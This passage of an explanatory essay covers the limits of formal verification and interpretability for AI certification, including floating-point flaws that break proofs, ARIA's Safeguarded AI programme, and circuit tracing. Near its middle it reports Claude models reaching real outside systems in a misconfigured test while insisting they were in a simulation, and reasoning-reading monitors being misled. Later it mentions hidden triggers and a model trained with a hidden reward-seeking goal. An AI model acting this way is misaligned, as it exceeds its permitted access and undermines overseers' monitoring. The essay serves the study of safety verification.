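By induction, a system that starts in one of these states never leaves them. The argument has the same form as the proof about the carries in the adder, and it doesn't require predicting the system's path. Three programs settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. The problem also includes a model of how the system moves, which must be right.

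Global proofs are also possible for some much larger networks if they have few inputs. Another set of problems uses networks with just two inputs and up to 67 million weights, many of them zero, and its properties cover the entire permitted square of inputs. α,β-CROWN and several other programs settled all 32 problems, although the networks have a special structure that suits fast methods.

Image and text networks are hard to verify both because they have so many possible inputs and because the property to be proved is hard to define. To prove that a network recognises every stop sign, someone would first need a precise definition of which arrays of pixels show a stop sign, and no such definition exists. A local property avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled.

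### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than networks built only from ReLU units, partly because attention multiplies vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) also points out that neither softmax nor layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors, has an exact form in linear arithmetic. A solver such as Reluplex therefore can't handle a standard Transformer unless it is modified. CROWN can still compute limits, but they may be too loose.

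The competition's Transformers classify small pictures into ten classes. They are deliberately small, with two or three layers, and use a simpler operation in place of layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is local, meaning that the network's answer for a given image must not change if each pixel's value shifts by up to 1/255 of its range.

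A program named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The lower figure is safer to rely on. The proposers had already removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so the set contains little that would expose a program that wrongly answers "proved". ACT also made ten errors on other sets.

In the competition's sentence classifier, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 ReLU units sorts the lists. One version is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human, and another deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated rephrasings and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. The program then had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found a counterexample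 in each of the other 662, though a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model, so there is no guarantee for a rephrasing that the language model places outside the box.

The small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, is the largest language model whose output these results cover. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether its most probable next token stays the same when every number in the tokens' vectors can change by up to 0.002. They knew of no earlier result that covered a model of this size from input to output. They could guarantee that the token stayed the same for 45 of 50 short texts when they compared only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 texts when they compared the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

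This is not a strict proof. To carry the limits through all the layers, the researchers approximate the network with a linear formula. They use samples to estimate how large the error can be, then double the estimate to be safe. They looked for a counterexample and found none, which supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

The guarantee for each text also doesn't extend to any other text, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into the nearest other token. It is relevant when someone can disturb the model's internal numbers, but it doesn't cover a user changing even one word.

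Zhang and colleagues proved properties of internal states in GPT-2's first layer without relying on sampled estimates. They studied two attention heads, components that each compute their own attention pattern, which both appear to find a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.001, the researchers could prove that one head keeps giving most attention to the same token for 57 of 60 sentences, but could not prove this for the other head on any sentence. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a different kind of statement, about a small circuit that closes quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size, for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. It modifies the model to make this possible and does not aim to verify the whole model.

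V4-Flash has about 2,300 times as many weights as the small GPT-2, and it accepts texts of a million tokens, while the tests of GPT-2's second layer used texts of eight. Verification time rises steeply as models grow. When Zhang and colleagues moved from the small GPT-2 to a version with 355 million weights, the time to check attention in the second layer rose from about 22 seconds per text to about 2,700. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes for individual units take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights among several chips solves only part of the problem.

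The difference in what the proofs cover is even greater. Someone certifying a chatbot would want a proof about all prompts, for example that none makes the model explain how to build a nerve agent. The GPT-2 results cover only a single next token, for inputs very close to a single text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that work on certifying Transformers has concentrated on resistance to small changes, and instead proposes proving limits on how often a language model produces harmful output. Such a limit would be more like the tolerated failure rate in a safety certificate than a proof for every input is.

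### When rounding breaks a proof

Even a correct proof about a small network can fail when the network runs, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The exact result is 1, but a computer using 64-bit floating-point numbers can get 0 because it rounds away the 1.

This is enough to turn the two-unit network into one that passes verification and misbehaves. Suppose someone adds a part that computes

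c = (2^53 + 1) − 2^53

and changes the output to y = h1 + h2 + 2(1 − c). In exact arithmetic c is 1, the new term disappears, and the proof that y never exceeds 1 still holds. On the computer c is 0, so the network outputs |x| + 2, which is above the limit of 1.5 for every input. If the software subtracts before it adds, c is 1 again and the fault vanishes. The same network can therefore meet its specification on one server and break it on another.

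Such failures can also occur in networks trained in the usual way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took one such network and a verifier that was supposed to be complete, and found inputs on which the running network contradicted the verifier's claims. They also built networks that led another verifier to wrong conclusions. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so there may be no single computation for the proof to describe.

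The competition had the same problem. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample even if it missed the specification by a small margin, so one program could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a program that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the results in borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation.

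Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to model rounding accurately or allow for the largest possible rounding error. Interval arithmetic can do the latter by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say that its proofs remain valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't guarantee this for graphics chips. Allowing for rounding doesn't change the result for the original two-unit network, because the proven limit of 1 is far below 1.5, but a proof with a margin of a millionth might fail.

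Routines that always add numbers in the same order, like those that make a language model's output repeatable, also help because they give the verifier one definite computation to analyse. The proof then applies to that software on that type of chip, and a company that moves the network to different hardware has to check whether the proof still holds.

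## What a proof about a network leaves out: the specification and the world

Even a proof that allows for every rounding error shows only that a model of the system meets a written specification, provided the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. The delivery robot could therefore run into a worker even if its proof had no mistakes.

Suppose the robot drives at v = 2 metres per second and takes r = 0.5 seconds to react. Once it brakes on a dry floor, it loses a = 2 metres per second of speed every second. Before it stops, it covers a distance of

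vr + v² / (2a)

which is 1 metre while it reacts and 1 metre while it brakes. A verifier proves that the network always orders the brakes on when a worker is 2.5 metres ahead, so the robot stops half a metre short of anyone standing in its way. Then somebody mops the floor, and a falls to 1. The robot now needs 3 metres, and it hits the worker at 1 metre per second. The proof contains no error, but it was a proof about a dry floor.

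*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the real system as one of the qualities that make formal verification good evidence in a safety case.

### "Avoid a collision" and "do no harm"

Engineers can write "the robot must not touch a worker while it is moving" as a formula, because the rule is about positions, sizes and speeds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes such specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers. A specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian or a stop sign in pixels, but a formula can state that a car must not hit anything.

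No one has yet written such a formula for "do no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

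Developers can use a measurable substitute for harm, but the substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. If the robot's makers measured harm by how often workers press a complaint button, a capable system could score well by keeping workers from reaching the button. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

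*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that when language models translate ordinary sentences into formulas, the results usually follow the formal language's grammar but often miss the sentence's meaning. For example, "The robot must stop for workers" might become a formula that covers workers in front of the robot but not someone standing behind it when it reverses. A proof of that formula would give the certifier false assurance that the robot stops for all workers.

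### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI, the research programme behind Tegmark's proposal for provable safety bounds, tries to bring the surroundings into the proof. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what happens in the world after each output of the AI. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale:

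| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
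| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated testing that uses internal states to choose new inputs | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier tests inputs automatically and measures how much remains untested. From level 9, it proves a limit on the probability of failure. But a high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. If the world model is at level 1, meaning it is a trained simulator that nobody understands, even the best proof applies only to the simulator.

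No level requires forecasting the AI's internal states. Some testing methods use those states to find failures faster, but the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". The programme seeks a bound on the probability of harm, which may be zero, as in an ordinary proof, or a small value that society has agreed to accept.

The world model does not have to predict what people will do, either. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. For the robot, engineers might assume only that workers never walk faster than 1.5 metres per second and that the floor may be wet. Under these assumptions, the robot takes up to 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop, during which a worker can come 3.75 metres closer. If it brakes whenever someone is within 6.75 metres, it will stop before anyone can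 reach it, wherever they walk. This rule also means that it will hardly move in a busy hall.

A bound can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the robot makes ten decisions per second, the guarantee is 99% for the first 17 minutes (10,000 steps) but only 37% for the first 28 hours. The robot may well do better, because the formula counts every mistake in the model as an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

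### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI (ARIA, *Funded projects*). The original plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within proven limits. The programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in a narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems.

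The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. General models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that Dalrymple has since become technical adviser and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

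The programme starts with cybersecurity, and in September 2026 it was still accepting applications for funding in that area. One possible demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where equipment that once had its own wires now communicates over the internet. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Most of this work concerns software that AI agents write and prove correct, so the proofs are about the software and not the language model that wrote it. The work also covers neural networks that control machines, which researchers hope to verify with certificates. A certificate might be a quantity, similar to energy, that the controller never increases. If the quantity is higher in every dangerous state than in the starting state, the machine can never reach a dangerous state.

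Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

### Can anyone model physics, biology and people?

Two critics doubt that people can supply such assumptions for the most serious dangers: Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Steve Omohundro, who developed proposals for provably safe systems with Tegmark, also replied to Dickson.

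Dickson mainly objects that proofs work on systems of symbols, and that physics, biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules that could be written as symbols. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

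Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and three imaginary springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the springs' error, so the robot is evidence that a rough model can work in practice, but not that it can support a guarantee.

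Omohundro and Tegmark would start with the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the idea, engineers would build simple sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs rest on those of the parts. This would address much of Dickson's worry about transistors, but not conditions outside the hardware, such as the wind on Mars.

The argument is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Omohundro and Tegmark proposed requiring them to verify that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann answers that a guarantee against viral infection doesn't require a simulation of the human body. A program could check each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it lets the virus in. This test would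 also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is beyond current capabilities. It would also miss a sequence that does harm without infecting cells, such as a gene for a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues list a more modest version among the easier tasks, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is feasible because somebody can list the pathogens, but the guarantee covers only those on the list.

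People are harder still to model. A limit on how fast people walk is enough to keep the robot from hitting anyone, but there is no comparable limit on what a reader might do with a chatbot's answer. If a proof had to cover every possible reaction, almost no answer would pass. Ammann concedes this and does not consider guaranteed safe AI promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain. She thinks it is better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that people understand scientifically.

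### Starting data, specifications and the right machine

Dickson also argues that even a perfect set of rules is useless without detailed data about the starting conditions. One of his examples is a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann answers that exact predictions require such detail, but limits often don't. The robot's stopping rule supports this, since it needs only an upper limit on the robot's speed and a lower limit on the distance to the nearest worker. Dickson's objection is stronger for medicine and biology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that nobody can deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. The objection is weaker for the hardware that Omohundro and Tegmark propose, because its makers choose its starting state.

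The objection that useful specifications are lacking has received the weakest answers. Dickson asks how anyone would define misinformation when a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Ammann replies that engineers can specify the states a system must avoid without defining safety as a whole. They can also pair a capable controller with a simple backup, such as the robot's brakes, and prove only that the backup can always take over in time. Omohundro and Tegmark similarly suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as securing a computer so that nobody can log in without the right credentials. All of these replies apply only to problems for which someone can write a specification, so they don't help with a chatbot that must avoid misleading its users.

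Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model only moves the problem, because the developers must now convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions help a certifier, who can read "a = 2" in the robot's world model and test it in the main hall with a wet mop and a stopwatch. They help less when they are about society and no one knows how to test them.

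Finally, the certifier needs to know that the machine on the factory floor is the one described in the proof, because it might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. In her 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, she still treats this as a research problem, especially where a regulator has to rely on a proof that somebody else produced.

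### What cheaper proofs change

For decades, one of the best arguments against formal verification was the effort it required. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved the correctness of about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and they had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked properly. In a later programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. But as Ammann notes, the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system.

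AI is getting better at proving theorems. In the reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he believed this would make many safety applications possible. Ammann pointed out that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year.

Proving an already formalised statement is only part of the work, though. The seL4 team had to specify what a kernel should do and then prove that real code did it. A closer comparison is *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), in which one specialist and a group of AI agents verified a whole technology stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design. That took about a two-hundredth of the human labour behind seL4, although the systems differ and the proofs may not be equally strong. The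 specialist used ordinary consumer subscriptions and found that, at the speed of AI, machine checking saves work overall. One project by an expert in formal methods may not be typical, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also expects AI to make verified infrastructure practical where it used to take too much work.

The objection about cost has therefore become much weaker for ordinary software, including the software that surrounds an AI model and limits what it can do. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed using AI to write verified software, but he doubted that such software would match neural networks at what they do best, so some networks would remain in use without a proof.

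Making proofs easier to produce helps less with those networks. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for verification tools. AI agents might find better methods, but they cannot find a short proof where none exists, and the complexity results for ReLU networks suggest that sometimes none will.

AI proof search leaves the objections about specifications and the world almost untouched. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof, but the theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what that means. No one has written a comparably precise statement of "this chatbot does no harm", and an AI agent can't start searching for a proof until someone does. Dickson anticipated this when he wrote that AI would help mainly with proofs, although many of the hardest problems come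 earlier, in the modelling and the specification. Agents can help there too, for example by suggesting cases that a specification has overlooked, but people still have to decide whether the result is what they meant and whether its assumptions hold where the system will run.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Such an assumption proved false in a series of cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error the models were connected to the open internet.

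Suppose a certifier had a proof that the model could not affect any outside system as long as the test environment had no outside connection. The proof could have been correct for any model, whatever its internal states. But the environment did have an outside connection, so the proof would have guaranteed nothing.

The models could have noticed the mistake, but they handled the evidence poorly. One tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped once it concluded that the internet was real, though in most reruns it carried on. Another identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the model kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until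 the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic describes the models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless. It also believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents.

Ammann relies on run-time monitors to detect when reality departs from the world model. Anthropic later tested several monitors on these incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but others that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor can thus take on a false assumption from the system it is watching. An independent check, such as trying to reach an outside server before the test begins, does not depend on anything the model writes.

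Anthropic also compared what the models wrote with their activations. In the most serious case, the comparison gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

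## How much of a model's internal state can be read or forecast

Anthropic was able to compare its models' statements with their activations only because researchers can now read some of what activations represent. A certifier who wants to rely on such readings needs to know how much of a model's internal state they cover and whether they would reveal a hidden trigger.

### Why single units are hard to read

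Each unit in the two-unit network has one clear meaning. Each layer of a language model contains a smaller network whose units researchers call neurons, but many of these neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A single idea can also involve many neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap that Turner thought would make even a two-layer model hard to predict. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts, and uses these patterns:

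cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a concept by multiplying the stored pair by the concept's pattern, entry by entry, adding the two results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If the stored pair is (1, 0), the check for "cat" gives 1 and the checks for "car" and "tree" give 0. Two numbers are therefore enough to tell three concepts apart. A picture with a cat and a car produces (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for both return 0.5, which is weaker but still right. If all three things are in the picture, the patterns cancel out and every check returns 0, so the scheme works only for concepts that rarely occur together. The first number alone cannot distinguish cars from trees, because it is −0.5 for both.

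### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this overlap. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf

Training adjusts the tables W and V and the numbers b to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. In the example with three concepts, a good autoencoder would turn (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0, 1), which anyone who knows the order of the features can read as "tree". Nobody gives the autoencoder the patterns or their names. It has to find the patterns in a large number of activation vectors, and researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

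A transcoder works similarly, but it computes its features from the input to a layer's smaller network and uses them to predict that network's output. Replacing the network with the transcoder lets researchers follow a computation from one feature to the next.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the researchers gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, or has simply memorised the answer. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), and has five steps:

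1. The researchers train a transcoder that covers all the layers. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Where the transcoder's values differ from the model's, they add an error term that makes up the difference. They copy the attention patterns from the model without explaining them.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
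4. They delete the features and connections that matter least to the answer. With the usual settings, this removes about nine tenths of the items, while the share of the behaviour that the rest explain falls by 20%.
5. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar meanings.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. In this one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. A shortcut that bypasses the Texas features also contributes.

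The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

An explanation of this kind can support a certificate if it accounts for most of the computation, correctly predicts how changing the state changes the behaviour, and holds on inputs nobody has examined. The Dallas graph predicts the effects of such changes well, but it accounts for much less of the computation than the neat diagram suggests.

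### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so this figure is a rough guide to how often the method works, not a measure of how much of the model they understood. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

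Part of the gap is in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Another part is in attention, because a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". If a hidden trigger worked by redirecting attention, the graph would leave out the decisive step.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well a transcoder does without error terms. They used a small 18-layer model and a varied set of prompts, excluding those that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the smaller networks, the most probable next token stayed the same for half of the prompts. Error terms make the match exact, but they must be recalculated for every prompt, so a graph for one prompt doesn't explain the next.

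Low coverage matters most when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an inspection finds a quarter of such faults. If it finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has a fault falls only from 10% to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that, in a safety case, their own method's failure to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

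### Changing a state to see what happens

Interventions provide better evidence than labels, because a wrong explanation usually predicts the wrong effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

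Somebody who read the state at the line break could therefore have forecast a word that the model would write several tokens later. Such a forecast is possible only once the model is running. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or the transcoder missed it.

These experiments resemble Turner's harder prediction test, which would require developers to foresee the effects of altered activations, but here the researchers chose the alterations themselves. Their technique also holds some activations fixed during an intervention, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. They most trust the effects on the model's output, where agreement is not automatic.

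Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give a reason to be careful even with evidence of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, classifiers trained on activations and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. For the Dallas graph, one such test would be to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and see whether equally convincing groups of features appear.

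### Sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from the training examples. They compared this approach with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum is above a threshold. Building a probe doesn't require knowing what any unit or feature means.

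The probes did better and need very little compute. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion. Autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as finding misleading patterns in data, but simple methods achieved similar results.

These findings weaken the idea that a tool which produces readable features must also be good at recognising danger. A detector that relies on an autoencoder's features loses any useful information in the parts of the activation vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, whereas a probe works on the whole vector. The findings don't contradict the Dallas graph, because Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model reaches one answer, while Smith and colleagues compared methods for detecting a known danger on new inputs.

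The advantage of probes depends on having labelled examples. Developers can collect prompts about weapons and train a probe to find more of them, but they have no examples of a trigger they don't know about. Features can help in that case, as Lindsey and colleagues show with a model deliberately given the hidden goal of doing whatever the flawed scoring system used in its training would rate highly. They expected features for the system's flaws to be active only when those flaws were relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. An auditor who looked for features that are always active in conversations might have noticed the goal without suspecting it beforehand.

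### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for clarity. In an OpenAI project the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks both results reflected the tools and models of the time more than neural networks in general.

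*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata accepts that they depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as ordinary growth from one meaning to a neighbouring one, but a stricter judge might count two jobs.

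In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's computation. One neuron in a Llama model activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the gospel writer John. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases, making the token "John" more likely. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of occasions, whereas Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, so neither figure directly confirms the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This is consistent with the idea that facts are spread across many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts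 related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like V4-Flash, uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks to zero, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would become active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one.

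In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the activations that the judge had predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. By this test, descriptions predict what neurons do, at least when the neurons are strongly active.

Coverage is harder to assess. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need 79 hours to read the state behind a single token of the largest model. The share also depends on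 which neurons are counted. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, inneratom-ai puts it at about 18% instead of 7.8% when the sub-network that processes every token is included.

A small rise in average error can also hide what a certifier is looking for. Deleting unit t from the altered two-unit network changes its average output by only 0.2%, yet t is responsible for every forbidden output. If 2% of neuron poles remain unexplained in a model with a million neurons, that leaves 40,000 poles, and the trigger needed only three units.

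No one knows how well the descriptions hold on strange inputs, either. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying them on gibberish, on tokens known to make models behave oddly, and on prompts written to get round a model's rules. Tigges and colleagues partly did this by using descriptions to write new texts, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such texts confirm that a neuron activates on inputs that match its description, but an auditor looking for a trigger needs to find inputs that activate a neuron and that its description doesn't cover.

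The evidence on neurons agrees with Google DeepMind's for known dangers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more useful for unknown problems. Comparing a modified model with the original, neuron by neuron, helped an auditor find behaviours trained into the modified one. This method requires the original model, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that was already there.

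The dispute over superposition matters less for certification than it may seem. If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip the autoencoder and its errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already traced circuits through neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. But even if neurons are readable, researchers still have to show how thousands of them combine, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

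### Turning an explanation into a proof

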